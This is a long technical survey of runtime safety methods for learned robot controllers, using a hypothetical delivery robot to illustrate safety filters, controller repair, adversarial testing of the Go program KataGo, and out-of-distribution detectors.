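A filter prevents only the harms its rule covers. Hobbs and colleagues define the admissible states by a list of inequalities, one for each safety constraint, so a state that satisfies them all counts as admissible even if something else is badly wrong. The delivery robot's rule about obstacles ahead does not stop it from reversing over someone's foot or driving off a kerb. Some harms are hard to express in terms of what the sensors measure. A company might want its robot never to frighten a horse, but it would first have to specify how close the robot may come and how fast it may move.

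Added rules can conflict with each other. Suppose a robot must stay at least a metre from anyone in front of it and must never stop on a road crossing. If a pedestrian stops in front of it halfway across, braking would break the second rule, and there may be no room to steer around the person. Engineers can rank the rules in advance, but then they have to predict which harm will be worse in situations they have not seen.

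### A wrong model

Even a complete rule gives no protection if the model predicts the wrong outcome. Suppose the company builds a larger robot for roads that travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Its stopping distance, v²/(2μg), is about 16 m on dry tarmac with a friction coefficient μ of 0.7, and about 57 m on ice with μ = 0.2. Approaching a stationary car at full speed would count as safe under a braking rule tuned to dry ground until only 16 m remained. If the robot then braked on ice, it would hit the car at nearly 13 m/s.

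The same mistake would affect all three designs. It would make the Simplex module's recoverable set too large and the value of h too high. In the shield's row of cells, the first braking command might have no effect on ice. A robot at speed 2 with one free cell ahead would then crash, although the shield had classified that state as safe.

The original pavement robot has more margin. Its rule makes it brake at one metre, and at 1.5 m/s it needs 0.16 m to stop on dry ground and 0.57 m on ice (μ = 0.2). But if its brakes took half a second to respond, it would travel another 0.75 m first. One metre would still be enough on dry ground, but on ice the robot would need 1.32 m.

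Designers can build uncertainty into the model. If the road robot always assumed μ = 0.2, it would be safe on both surfaces, but with 16 m of clear road ahead it could drive no faster than 8 m/s. It would still be unsafe on wet ice, where μ = 0.1. Hobbs and colleagues say that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe a Simplex system, in which a decision module can switch from the learned controller to a backup. They built it for a robot intended for urban tasks such as parcel delivery, which had to stay within 1 m of its path. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so they divided the possible bends into groups. For each group,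 they computed in advance the states from which the backup could return the robot to the path without breaking the limit. While the robot drives, the decision module estimates which bends lie ahead and permits only states that are recoverable for all of them. This gives the learned controller more freedom than a single region that has to be safe for every possible bend.

They then injected faults and varied how many 0.05-second control steps the decision module looked ahead. The table gives the largest deviation from the path in metres.

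| Steps ahead | Simulation that matches the model | Simulation with wheel slip, circular path | Physical robot, circular paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 5 | Not tested | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 10 | Not tested | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 15 | Not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

A one-step look-ahead kept the simulated robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs when it moved exactly as the model predicted, but failed badly on the physical robot. A ten-step look-ahead was enough in the simulation with wheel slip, but the physical robot broke the limit three times when the system switched between two backups. Only a 15-step look-ahead worked in every physical configuration. In a more realistic test on an urban track, with a learned controller and a 12-step look-ahead, the robot stayed within about 0.41 m of its path in three runs.

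The researchers found these settings by trial, so the proof does not cover them. They tested the 15-step setting in 70 interventions across all the physical configurations. If these interventions were independent, the rule of three would show only that fewer than about 4% of interventions lead to a violation, and only for similar faults and surfaces. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip and actuator delays to the offline analysis, which would better justify the margin, but only for the effects included in that analysis.

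### A state that the sensors do not reveal

A filter with a perfect model of both dry and icy ground still has to find out which one it is on. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how well any gate can do this. Suppose that driving at normal speed is safe on dry pavement and unsafe on ice. Let α be the chance that the gate's permitted set contains an unsafe action on ice, and β the chance that it blocks normal speed on dry ground. Let δ measure how much the sensor readings differ between the two surfaces, from 0 if they have identical distributions to 1 if they never overlap. Then:

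α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the readings are identical, a gate that permits normal speed 99% of the time on dry ground will also permit it 99% of the time on ice. If δ is 0.3 and the company wants α to be at most 5%, the gate must block normal speed at least 65% of the time on dry ground. Better software cannot improve on this, because the limit depends only on the information in the readings.

However, the company could have the robot briefly test its brakes, which would give different readings on ice and so increase δ. The robot could drive slowly enough to be safe on either surface, or hand over to a certified fallback whenever it cannot tell the surfaces apart. The company could also rule out ice in advance, for example by using only heated indoor walkways.

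Sensors can also give false readings. Al-Eryani studies monitors in mobile-phone networks, where an attacker may control some of the measurements. He considers monitors that intervene only when the system leaves its normal region. Under his assumptions, which include noise-free readings, such a monitor can guarantee safety against q corrupted channels if and only if the channels left after removing any 2q would still determine the system's state. In his later refinement, the remaining channels need to determine only the part of the state that matters for safety.

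A robot with three speedometers can tolerate one false reading because the other two agree. If it has only two and they disagree, it cannot determine which is right, but it can still act on the higher reading and slow down. This preserves safety but causes needless interventions. Redundant sensors help much less against a distribution shift that affects many of them together, such as fog that obscures every camera's view.

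In many systems, a learned component produces the state estimate. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer to protect systems during operation, but warn that perception errors and distribution shift carry over into the symbolic descriptions that formal methods use. For example, a filter that keeps a robot a metre away from pedestrians protects only the pedestrians that its vision system detects.

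### No safe action left

The optimisation problem for a control barrier function may have no solution. For the braking function h, full braking is a solution as long as h ≥ 0 and the brakes can deliver the assumed deceleration, which they can't on ice. With two constraints, such as keeping clear of a wall on the left and a cyclist on the right, every action that satisfies one may violate the other.

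Jäger and colleagues note that such filters check only the current step and can therefore steer a system into a state where no permitted action remains. The safety guarantee also no longer holds if the solver fails or takes too long, which is more likely when the system's motion does not depend linearly on the action. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can repeatedly switch the constraint on and off, which makes the robot's movements jerky and wears out its actuators.

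Simplex reduces this risk by keeping a backup available at all times. Some versions store a sequence of commands that has already passed the check, and carry it out if the next check does not finish in time. According to Al-Eryani's analysis, the backup must have more control authority than the learned controller, since it may have to undo what the controller has just done. A stop that satisfies the filter's rule can still be dangerous if it leaves the robot on tram tracks.

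### Filters that adapt or withdraw

One reply to these objections is that a shield can update its model during operation. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield that does this. A monitor counts how often each outcome follows each action in each state, and converts the counts into probabilities. At regular intervals, the software computes a new shield from the updated model. In a demonstration with traffic lights, the shielded controller keeps traffic moving after a motorway accident diverts cars onto smaller roads, whereas the unshielded controller causes a jam.

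For the delivery robot, the main difficulty is how slowly the shield adapts. Suppose the shield starts with counts of one normal stop and one slide, then records 98 more normal stops. It now estimates the chance of sliding as 1 in 100. On the first icy morning, the robot slides ten times in a row, but the estimate rises only to 11 in 110, or 10%. Giving more weight to recent stops would speed this up, but the estimate would still rise only after the robot had slid. Learning from failures in this way is more acceptable when the failures are traffic jams than when they are collisions. Pranger and colleagues' shield also optimises a long-run average cost, so it does not guarantee that a particular event will never happen.

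The method also assumes that engineers already know the model's structure and that only the probabilities need updating. If the model has no variable for the type of surface, the shield will average stops on dry ground and on ice together, and the result will be wrong for both. An adaptive shield therefore still needs states that distinguish the conditions that matter, and it has to identify which state it is in.

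Another option is to withdraw from situations that the filter cannot handle, most simply by narrowing the operational design domain. In the invented winter figures for the delivery robot, the patches leave 140 slides and 20 dangerous stops per 10,000 trips. Suppose the company cancels all trips when the temperature is below 3 °C, which removes 3,000 trips, including 120 that would have ended in a slide. If a cancelled trip counts as safe, the patches now handle 180 of the 200 trips on which the controller alone would fail, up from 60, so coverage rises from 30% to 90%. The uncovered remainder also includes the 20 dangerous stops, which the patches themselves cause. If the temperature limit does not affect those stops, the remainder falls from 160 to 40 per 10,000 planned trips. This improvement needs no model of braking on ice, but it requires cancelling 2,880 trips on which the robot would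 not have slid. The remaining 20 slides happen on warmer days, perhaps on wet leaves, because temperature is only a rough guide to grip.

*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that makes such restrictions automatically during operation. (ODD stands for operational design domain.) Its test case is a simulated autonomous ship. The model defines each situation by the density of two types of vessel nearby and the time to a possible collision, and gives the probabilities of moving from one situation to another or to a failure. As new data arrive, SAVE updates these probabilities and computes the risk of failure. If the risk is too high, it finds the most critical situation and turns it into a sink state, from which the ship must not continue. It then recalculates the risk and repeats these steps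 until the risk is acceptable or it reaches a preset limit on the number of exclusions. In the simulation, excluding a situation corresponds to a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

The ship violated its safety requirements in all 20 test variants without SAVE and met them in 14 with it. But the requirements were very loose, since the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations only had to be below 95%. Part of the improvement also comes from the model itself, which treats a crash stop as a sink state with no path to a failure. A real ship's safety after a crash stop depends on what the vessels around it do next.

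SAVE also needs to recognise the current situation. The ship has to detect other vessels, classify them as one of the two types and estimate their distance. Engineers must have listed the possible failures beforehand. In the tests, the researchers represented unforeseen conditions by randomly changing the probabilities of moving between situations already in the model. A drifting container would be harder to handle because it fits neither vessel type. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that a system might not be able to detect when it has left its operational design domain.

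A filter can at least compare its predictions with what happens. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that restricts a learner to verified actions while the environment behaves as the safety proof assumes. When the method detects that the environment has departed from the model, it lifts the restriction, and the learner may then choose unsafe actions. An extended version also gives the learner an incentive to return to states that the model covers. The delivery robot could make a similar comparison each time it brakes. Slowing down less than its model predicted would be evidence of ice, but the robot would already be sliding.

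## Retuning and repairing the controller

A filter leaves the policy's mistakes in place and has to correct them every time. If the delivery robot's policy always steers too close to a certain lamp post, the braking rule will stop the robot there on every trip. Retuning removes the mistake from the policy, but it may change the robot's behaviour somewhere else.

### Learning from a safety controller's interventions

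*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses a filter's corrections as training data. The filter is a Simplex-style safety controller that overrides the learned policy whenever it predicts a violation. The method needs the policy's parameters, a safety requirement and an approximate model of the dynamics, but not the original training data.

In the basic version, the two controllers drive together, and the engineers record each state and the action the system took, including overrides. They train the policy further on all the recordings and repeat the process until the safety controller does not intervene in a whole batch of runs. The result is statistical evidence, which is weaker than a proof. In the paper's driving test, a batch had ten runs. Even if those runs were independent, ten without an override would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than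 about 26% of runs need one.

Copying the overrides can also make the policy worse at its task. Suppose a run has H steps that each cost at most 1, and the original policy was the best possible for its task. Let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the probabilities that the safety controller intervenes in at least one, two and three states during a run. Zhou and colleagues prove that the interventions add at most this much to the expected cost:

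ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

With 100 steps and probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0.5%, the bound is about 37. Two-thirds of it comes from the rare runs with three or more interventions. A policy that copied the overrides perfectly would have the same cost.

A second version of the method is designed to avoid the loss. It slightly changes the actions in the basic version's safe runs to bring them closer to the original policy's choices without breaking the safety rule. The engineers then train on the changed runs. The researchers compared both versions in Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. They added a speed limit at the top, which the original policy broke. That policy averaged 83.8 steps. The basic repair averaged 89.3 and the second version 84.9, with no speeding and no interventions.

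The driving test used a simulated roundabout with a patch of road that had no grip. The original policy skidded out of its lane and stayed out. Both repaired policies returned to the lane without help, although the basic one slowed to 2.4 m/s at one point and the other only to 5.2 m/s. Repair was also more practical than leaving the safety controller in charge, because the safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average to find a safe action and the car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds. That delay is workable only in a simulator, which can be paused until the action is found.

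Zhou and colleagues then removed the slippery patch. The basic repaired policy cut towards the centre of the roundabout and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary. It had learned, perhaps through overfitting, to steer inwards where the car used to skid. The policy from the second version stayed in its lane.

### Forgetting

When training a network on new cases damages what it could already do, machine-learning researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same parameters affect the output for many different inputs. Training adjusts them to reduce the error on the new examples, and this calculation doesn't account for situations those examples leave out.

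A small amount of forgetting can offset a large repair because successful trips are much more common than failures. In the invented winter figures for the delivery robot, slippery pavements cause 140 failures per 10,000 trips. Suppose retraining eliminates all of them but breaks 1% of the 9,780 trips that used to go well. That adds about 98 failures, leaving a net gain of about 42 successful trips per 10,000.

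Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, measured forgetting and developed a method to prevent it. They divided the possible starting states into small regions and ran a verifier on each. If a region passes, the controller provably succeeds from every state in it. The verifier is cautious, so the controller may also succeed in regions that don't pass. To find actual failures, the researchers also tested 100 random starting states in each region.

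The repair makes random changes to the network's parameters. It keeps changes that improve the controller's behavior in a failing region, and occasionally one that doesn't, so the search can escape dead ends. But it rejects any change that causes a failure from a sampled state in a protected region. Each repaired region then becomes protected, and the verifier checks everything again at the end.

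The researchers tested this on Mountain Car and on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay within a range of distances from a pipe for 30 seconds.

| | Underwater vehicle | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Regions in total | 2,000 | 900 |
| Regions with proven success before repair | 141 | 366 |
| Regions with observed failures before repair | 896 | 523 |
| Failed regions repaired without protection | 730 (81.4%) | 189 (36.1%) |
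| Proven regions lost without protection | 9 | 29 |
| Failed regions repaired with protection | 730 (81.4%) | 123 (23.5%) |
| Proven regions lost with protection | 0 | 0 |

Protection did not reduce the number of repairs for the underwater vehicle, but it reduced the number by 66 in Mountain Car. Gradient ascent, a method closer to ordinary network training, made no repairs in either test when it had to avoid causing failures from the protected states. For the underwater vehicle, every step it tried caused a failure from at least one protected state.

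A region counts as "repaired" here if all 100 states sampled from it now succeed. This is weaker than a proof, because by the rule of three up to about 3% of the region could still fail. For the underwater vehicle, the number of proven regions rose only from 141 to 173, so at most 32 of the 730 repaired regions were proven.

The method also leaves out regions that neither passed the verifier nor showed a failure. Mountain Car had 11 of these. After the protected repair, 400 of the original 523 failed regions still failed, but 410 regions had failures in total. Since no proven region was lost, ten of the 11 unprotected regions must have started to fail.

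### Repairs based on a failed proof

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, repair a controller without changing the network's parameters. Their method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and choose one action for each. Besides the controller, engineers supply a model of the dynamics, the sets of starting and unsafe states, and a list of alternative actions.

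ReachECO first computes the set of states that the system could reach at each step. It rounds these sets outwards so that it never misses a reachable state, although they may include some that the real system cannot reach. If a set touches an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different action that would keep the system safe. If there isn't one, it goes back a step and searches again.

In the earlier shield example, speeding up from 1 to 2 with two free cells ahead made a collision unavoidable one step later. ReachECO would find no repair there, so it would go back to the previous step, where staying at speed 1 leaves enough room to stop. The shield would block the faster command every time during operation, whereas ReachECO would replace it in the controller before the robot sets off.

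Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver searches for one set of actions that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. If the solver fails, ReachECO looks for earlier repairs, and returns "unknown" if it reaches the starting states without a solution. If the solver succeeds, ReachECO adds a small circuit that corrects the output in the repaired cells and leaves every other command unchanged. The new actions may lead the system into states it never reached before, so ReachECO repeats the safety analysis from the earliest step affected.

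Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always finishes and that any controller it returns as safe is safe for the period analysed, under the supplied model. If the procedure tries every available action, it will find a repair whenever one exists, within the limits of its outward rounding and its division into cells.

In a cruise-control test, the car had to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for an unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When ReachECO and supervised fine-tuning were both given in advance the states that made a crash inevitable, ReachECO changed about 8% of the controller by the paper's measure, while supervised fine-tuning changed about 97% before it passed the same kind of check. Another fine-tuning method was given only the definition of a collision and trained for 200,000 more steps, but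 none of the resulting controllers was safe in every test run.

In a second test, a controller for a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 runs, but ReachECO's proof-based check found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the test runs almost never visited. The researchers could not tell whether these cells contained rare real failures or only appeared unsafe because of the outward rounding.

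The proof covers only the conditions that engineers include in the model. In the cruise-control test, the vehicle ahead travels at a constant speed, so the guarantee does not cover a driver who brakes. Engineers could add braking to the model, but only if they anticipated it. The tests also involved only a few variables, such as distance and relative speed. Kresse and colleagues describe larger systems as the most important remaining challenge, and a controller that works from camera images has thousands of inputs.

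### Rules that conflict with the training

A repair must also set a requirement that the controller can meet while still doing its job. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when new rules conflict with the original training. They patch the learned reward, the score that a policy is trained to maximise. Their software searches for states that score highly but break a rule, then lowers the score for those states and similar ones. A policy trained on the patched reward should learn to avoid them. In the standard version, the software rejects or narrows any patch that would lower the score of the demonstrated behaviour.

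One test used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, which earned points for crossing checkpoints. The new rules limited its speed, tilt and hip-joint speed. But about 78% of the states in the training data broke at least one rule, and the robot could still earn points while breaking them. Malomgré and Simoens compared the patches with a direct check that ran at every training step and reduced the learned reward whenever the robot broke a rule or left the range of the demonstrations.

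| Method | Average return | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| No patches | 2.89 | 88.4% |
| Compiled patches | 5.22 | 80.2% |
| Direct check, learned reward set to zero | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Direct check, gradual penalty | 1.72 | 1.6% |

The patches improved performance but prevented few violations. The direct checks prevented nearly all of them, but with the stricter version the robot barely moved, which makes violations easy to avoid. These results are exploratory, since most runs stopped about halfway through the planned training. The direct checks here are also weaker than a safety filter, because they penalise an action during training but do not block it.

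The patches did better where the demonstrations were neutral about the rules. In a simulated corridor shared by eight walking robots, the patches cut collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. At equal collision rates, the patched robots completed more of their task than robots trained with direct checks.

Even there, the rule had to suit the robot's movement. With four robots, a minimum separation of 0.35 of a corridor cell had almost no effect. A robot covered about that distance between decisions, so the rule took effect only one decision before contact, which was too late to turn. Raising the separation to 0.50 removed two-thirds of the collisions.

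Malomgré and Simoens also found that the same code with the same random seed produced 1.60 collisions on one type of processor and 2.00 on another. Tiny rounding differences had grown during training. A company that retrains a policy therefore has to test the exact version it will deploy, because repeating the training may produce a different controller.

### Adapting during operation

All the repairs so far happen before the robot goes back into service, and they depend on somebody having identified the problem. An online method adapts to a new condition while the robot is working. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, keep the original policy frozen and add a correction to each command:

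aₜ = π(oₜ) + rₜ

Here π(oₜ) is the policy's action and rₜ is the correction, called the residual. Before deployment, engineers record how the robot's joints move when everything works. During operation, the residual controller compares the actual movement with this reference and adjusts its own weights to reduce the difference. It keeps separate weights for different phases of a stride, so a correction for one phase does not disturb the others.

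A second mechanism strengthens the corrections only while a running average of the robot's reward stays well below its best value so far. Otherwise the corrections fade until the original policy alone controls the robot again.

The researchers tested three simulated robots with faults that were absent from the original policy's training. The table shows the average return (the total reward in a run) without and then with the corrections.

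| Robot | Weak actuators | Stiffer joints | More friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 3,612 → 7,239 | 5,093 → 7,502 | 11,958 → 19,517 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 4,542 → 5,622 | 3,816 → 4,728 | 3,796 → 4,551 |
| Humanoid | 8,168 → 13,981 | 10,108 → 15,282 | 11,099 → 19,825 |

The residual controller improved average return in all nine cases, though results varied widely between runs. A method that trained on faults in advance did slightly better on two of HalfCheetah's three faults, but worse than the unaided policy on every Ant and Humanoid fault in the table. The residual controller also recovered much of the lost performance when a fault that the other methods had not trained on suddenly appeared during a run.

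A robot can earn a higher return and still cause harm while doing so. The design limits the size of each correction, but a small correction can still be wrong, and Jayasinghe and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of stability. The method also needs a reward signal during operation. A simulator provides one at every step, but a delivery robot would need a substitute, such as the difference between its intended and measured speed.

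That signal also has to arrive in time. Suppose the delivery robot scores 1 at each step when it moves as intended and 0 when it slides. It updates a running average of these scores ten times a second, giving each new score a weight of 1%. If corrections begin once the average has dropped from 1 to 0.8, the robot has to slide for 23 steps, or 2.3 seconds. At 1.5 m/s, it would travel about 3.5 metres in that time. Giving new scores more weight would make the average react sooner, but would also make it respond to harmless bumps.

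The design suits faults in which the policy chooses the right movement but the body fails to carry it out. To avoid disturbing normal behaviour, it suppresses any correction that opposes the policy's action overall. If the policy accelerated towards a pedestrian it had failed to recognise, this rule would suppress any braking correction.

Other test-time methods adapt without a reward. Jayasinghe and colleagues mention some that update a network to make its predictions more confident. These methods come mostly from tasks such as classification, where a wrong answer does not change the next input. A controller that became more confident in a wrong steering command would drive the robot further off course.

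### Repairs tested by an adversary

The board game Go is a demanding test of repair, because researchers can train an opponent to look for weaknesses that remain after the repair. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had found that it could lose to the cyclic attack, in which the program builds a ring-shaped group of stones and does not respond when the attacker is about to capture it. Amateur players can easily learn to defend against this attack.

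The first defence added examples of the attack to KataGo's training. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker. But the researchers then trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, and it won 92% of its games with a slight variation of its old strategy. Another attacker won 91% of its games with a different trick, which gets the program to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo's developer also added examples of newly found attacks to the training. The researchers then trained another cyclic attacker, which won 56% of its games against the updated program even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

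In each of the second defence's nine rounds, the researchers trained the defender against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved defender. The final defender still beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because its training data included games from those rounds. However, the last attacker won up to 90% of its games, and won 42% even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games against a defender that searched 512 positions per move.

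For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The new program also lost to cyclic attacks, so the original network type was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which the program plays mostly against itself and may rarely see such positions.

These results suggest that one fix may not cover many related failures. The repaired programs handled the attacks they had trained on but lost to new ones that a human would see as minor variations. A company that trains its robot on one kind of roadworks barrier should therefore test other kinds before assuming the fix covers them.

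The win rates measure how often the program loses to attackers trained to beat it, which can be far higher than a repaired controller's failure rate in ordinary use. The attackers trained against a fixed copy of the program, so they could examine its response to any position and repeat whatever brought them closer to a win. Suppose a controller fails only under a particular combination of 27 independent yes-or-no conditions, each equally likely either way. That combination would occur by chance about once in 134 million trips. But an attacker who can set each condition and see whether the controller does slightly worse needs only 27 trials to find the combination, and can then cause the failure every time.

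A controller that loses 90% of its games to a trained attacker may rarely fail in normal service, because weather and traffic aren't chosen to exploit its weaknesses. People can look for those weaknesses, however, and if someone finds a trick that stops the delivery robot and shares it online, a failure that was once extremely rare could start to happen every day.

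## How out-of-distribution detectors work and where they fail

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector raises an alarm when the current input differs too much from a record of normal operation that engineers have given it. Unlike safety filters and repairs, it does not need somebody to have already described the danger or failure, so it can react to something nobody foresaw, such as a kind of roadworks barrier that the delivery robot has never encountered. But an input can differ from the training data in many ways, and every detector measures only some of them.

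### From an input to an alarm

In the delivery robot's detector, a neural network, often the steering network itself, reduces each camera image to a shorter list of numbers called features. A formula turns the features into a single score S(x), which should be higher for less familiar inputs. Engineers choose a threshold λ, and the detector raises an alarm whenever S(x) ≥ λ. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule to define detection for image classifiers.

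Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

### Four scores

The energy score uses the raw outputs of a classifier, called logits. Suppose the robot's network chooses between steering left, straight on and right, and gives option k the logit fₖ(x). The energy is:

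E(x) = −log Σ exp(fₖ(x))

The energy score is low when at least one option has a large logit and high when none does. Logits of 10, 9 and 9 give an energy of about −10.6, while logits of 2, 1 and 1 give about −2.6. In both cases the network assigns the first option a probability of 58%, so a detector that used only the highest probability would treat the two images alike. With the energy score, the second image counts as less familiar because its energy is higher. A policy that outputs a continuous steering angle has no logits, so the company would need a separate classifier to use this score.

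The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from their average in training:

D(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features for input x, μ is the average list, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. Suppose two of the features are the robot's speed and motor current, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the distance is about 4. If the current is two standard deviations above average and the speed is two below, perhaps because something is jamming a wheel, the distance is 80. The individual readings are equally unusual in both cases, but the second combination is far rarer.

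Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder e compresses the input and a decoder d tries to restore it:

Rec(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖²

Maguire and colleagues' emergency module uses reconstruction error, which marks an input as unfamiliar if the decoder restores it badly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) warns that a powerful autoencoder can also restore some unfamiliar inputs well, so a small error does not prove that an input is familiar.

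Ensemble disagreement uses M models, each trained on a different random sample of the same data. If model m predicts the next state ŝₘ, and s̄ is the average prediction, the score is:

V(x) = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

The models tend to agree where they have plenty of training data and differ where they have little. However, measuring their disagreement doesn't check the predictions against what happens next. Suppose five models have learned from braking on dry pavement. At 1.5 m/s, all five predict that the robot will stop in 0.16 m, and they predict the same on ice that looks like dry pavement. The robot needs 0.57 m on the ice, but the disagreement stays close to zero. A detector that compares the prediction with the outcome would find an error of 0.41 m.

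### Why scores miss unfamiliar inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most detectors for images measure the wrong thing. A network trained to tell some classes apart learns the features that help with that task, and nothing in its training requires it to learn others. They trained one on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had learned to separate cats from vehicles without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

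Larger networks trained on more varied data learn more useful features, but the improvement is slow. To estimate the limit, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest network, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on a difficult set of new object classes, though a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better. Real detectors did worse, partly because they could not identify which features mattered. Keeping only the most useful directions among the features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one set made detection worse on others.

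Scores based on a network's outputs fail differently because they measure doubt about which label is right, and a familiar image can have several right labels. When Li and colleagues used such scores to tell these images from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The network can also be confident about an unfamiliar image. With thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass, output-based scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 networks. These networks were image classifiers, but a steering network could make the same mistakes. It might be unsure whether to turn left or right at a familiar fork, and confidently steer straight across a frozen puddle unlike anything in its training data.

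A more direct approach is to model the probability of familiar inputs and raise an alarm when it is low. Even a perfect model of this kind can be a poor detector. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar values follow normal distributions centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect model assigns the same probability to −2 and 2, and using it as a detector gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Treating larger values as less familiar gives 0.92, but this requires knowing in which direction the unfamiliar values lie, which cannot be determined from the familiar data alone.

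Adding examples of unfamiliar inputs to the training data helps if the examples resemble what comes later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but did badly with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another method trains the network to be uncertain about a varied set of unfamiliar images. This improved detection of most new classes, but it reduced the network's accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions by more than 10%, which would be a bad trade-off for a robot that has to keep working in the rain.

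### Harmless changes

Rain also raises the question of whether an alarm is correct when the input has changed but the controller can still handle it. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested only whether a detector could separate familiar classes from new ones. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) added familiar objects in unfamiliar styles and counted alarms on them as errors. Methods that had been almost perfect on an older benchmark did much worse on this one. A score that used only low-level image statistics was also nearly perfect on the older benchmark, which suggests that a detector could do well there by reacting to style alone.

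*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) likewise found that every detector it tested responded to changes that left the correct label the same, such as image corruption. Zhang and colleagues then collected results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. No method was best on every dataset, and all had difficulty when they had to accept familiar objects in changed conditions. These results date from 2022 and 2023, but experiments in 2025 show that larger networks have not removed the problem. Li and colleagues, who ran those experiments, point out that engineers design networks to give the same output when an object's lighting or position changes, so those outputs are a poor signal that conditions have changed.

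### Thresholds and conformal p-values

A score needs a threshold before it can raise an alarm. The conformal p-value gives a way to choose one without knowing how the scores are distributed. The company sets aside n familiar inputs that it did not use for training and computes their scores. For a new input x, the p-value is:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least S(x)) / (n + 1)

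Suppose the company has 999 calibration images and raises an alarm when p ≤ 0.05. If 30 calibration scores are at least as high as the new image's score, p is 31/1,000, or 0.031, and the robot stops. It would still stop with 49 such scores, where p is 0.05, but would continue with 50, where p is 0.051.

The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, which means that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It triggers an alarm only if it is among the top 50, so the probability of a false alarm is 50/1,000, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. The argument works for any score, even a badly chosen one.

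The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 999 images, the actual rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The number of calibration images also limits how rare false alarms can be. The smallest possible p-value with 999 images is 0.001, so a company that wanted at most one false alarm in 10,000 images would need at least 9,999 calibration images. A robot that checks ten images a second would need a rate far below 5%, or some way to combine alarms over time.

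The argument does not refer to unfamiliar inputs, so it sets no limit on missed detections. If the company replaced its score with a random number, the false alarm rate would still be 5%, but the detector would miss 95% of unfamiliar images. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports a less extreme example from tests of 15 detectors on simulated control tasks. The researchers used familiar data to set thresholds, mostly so that about 5% of normal time steps would trigger an alarm, and the measured rates were all between 4.2% and 5.1%. But when they instead chose thresholds that caught 95% of abnormal steps, the best detector also raised an alarm on 13% of normal steps, and the worst on 83%.

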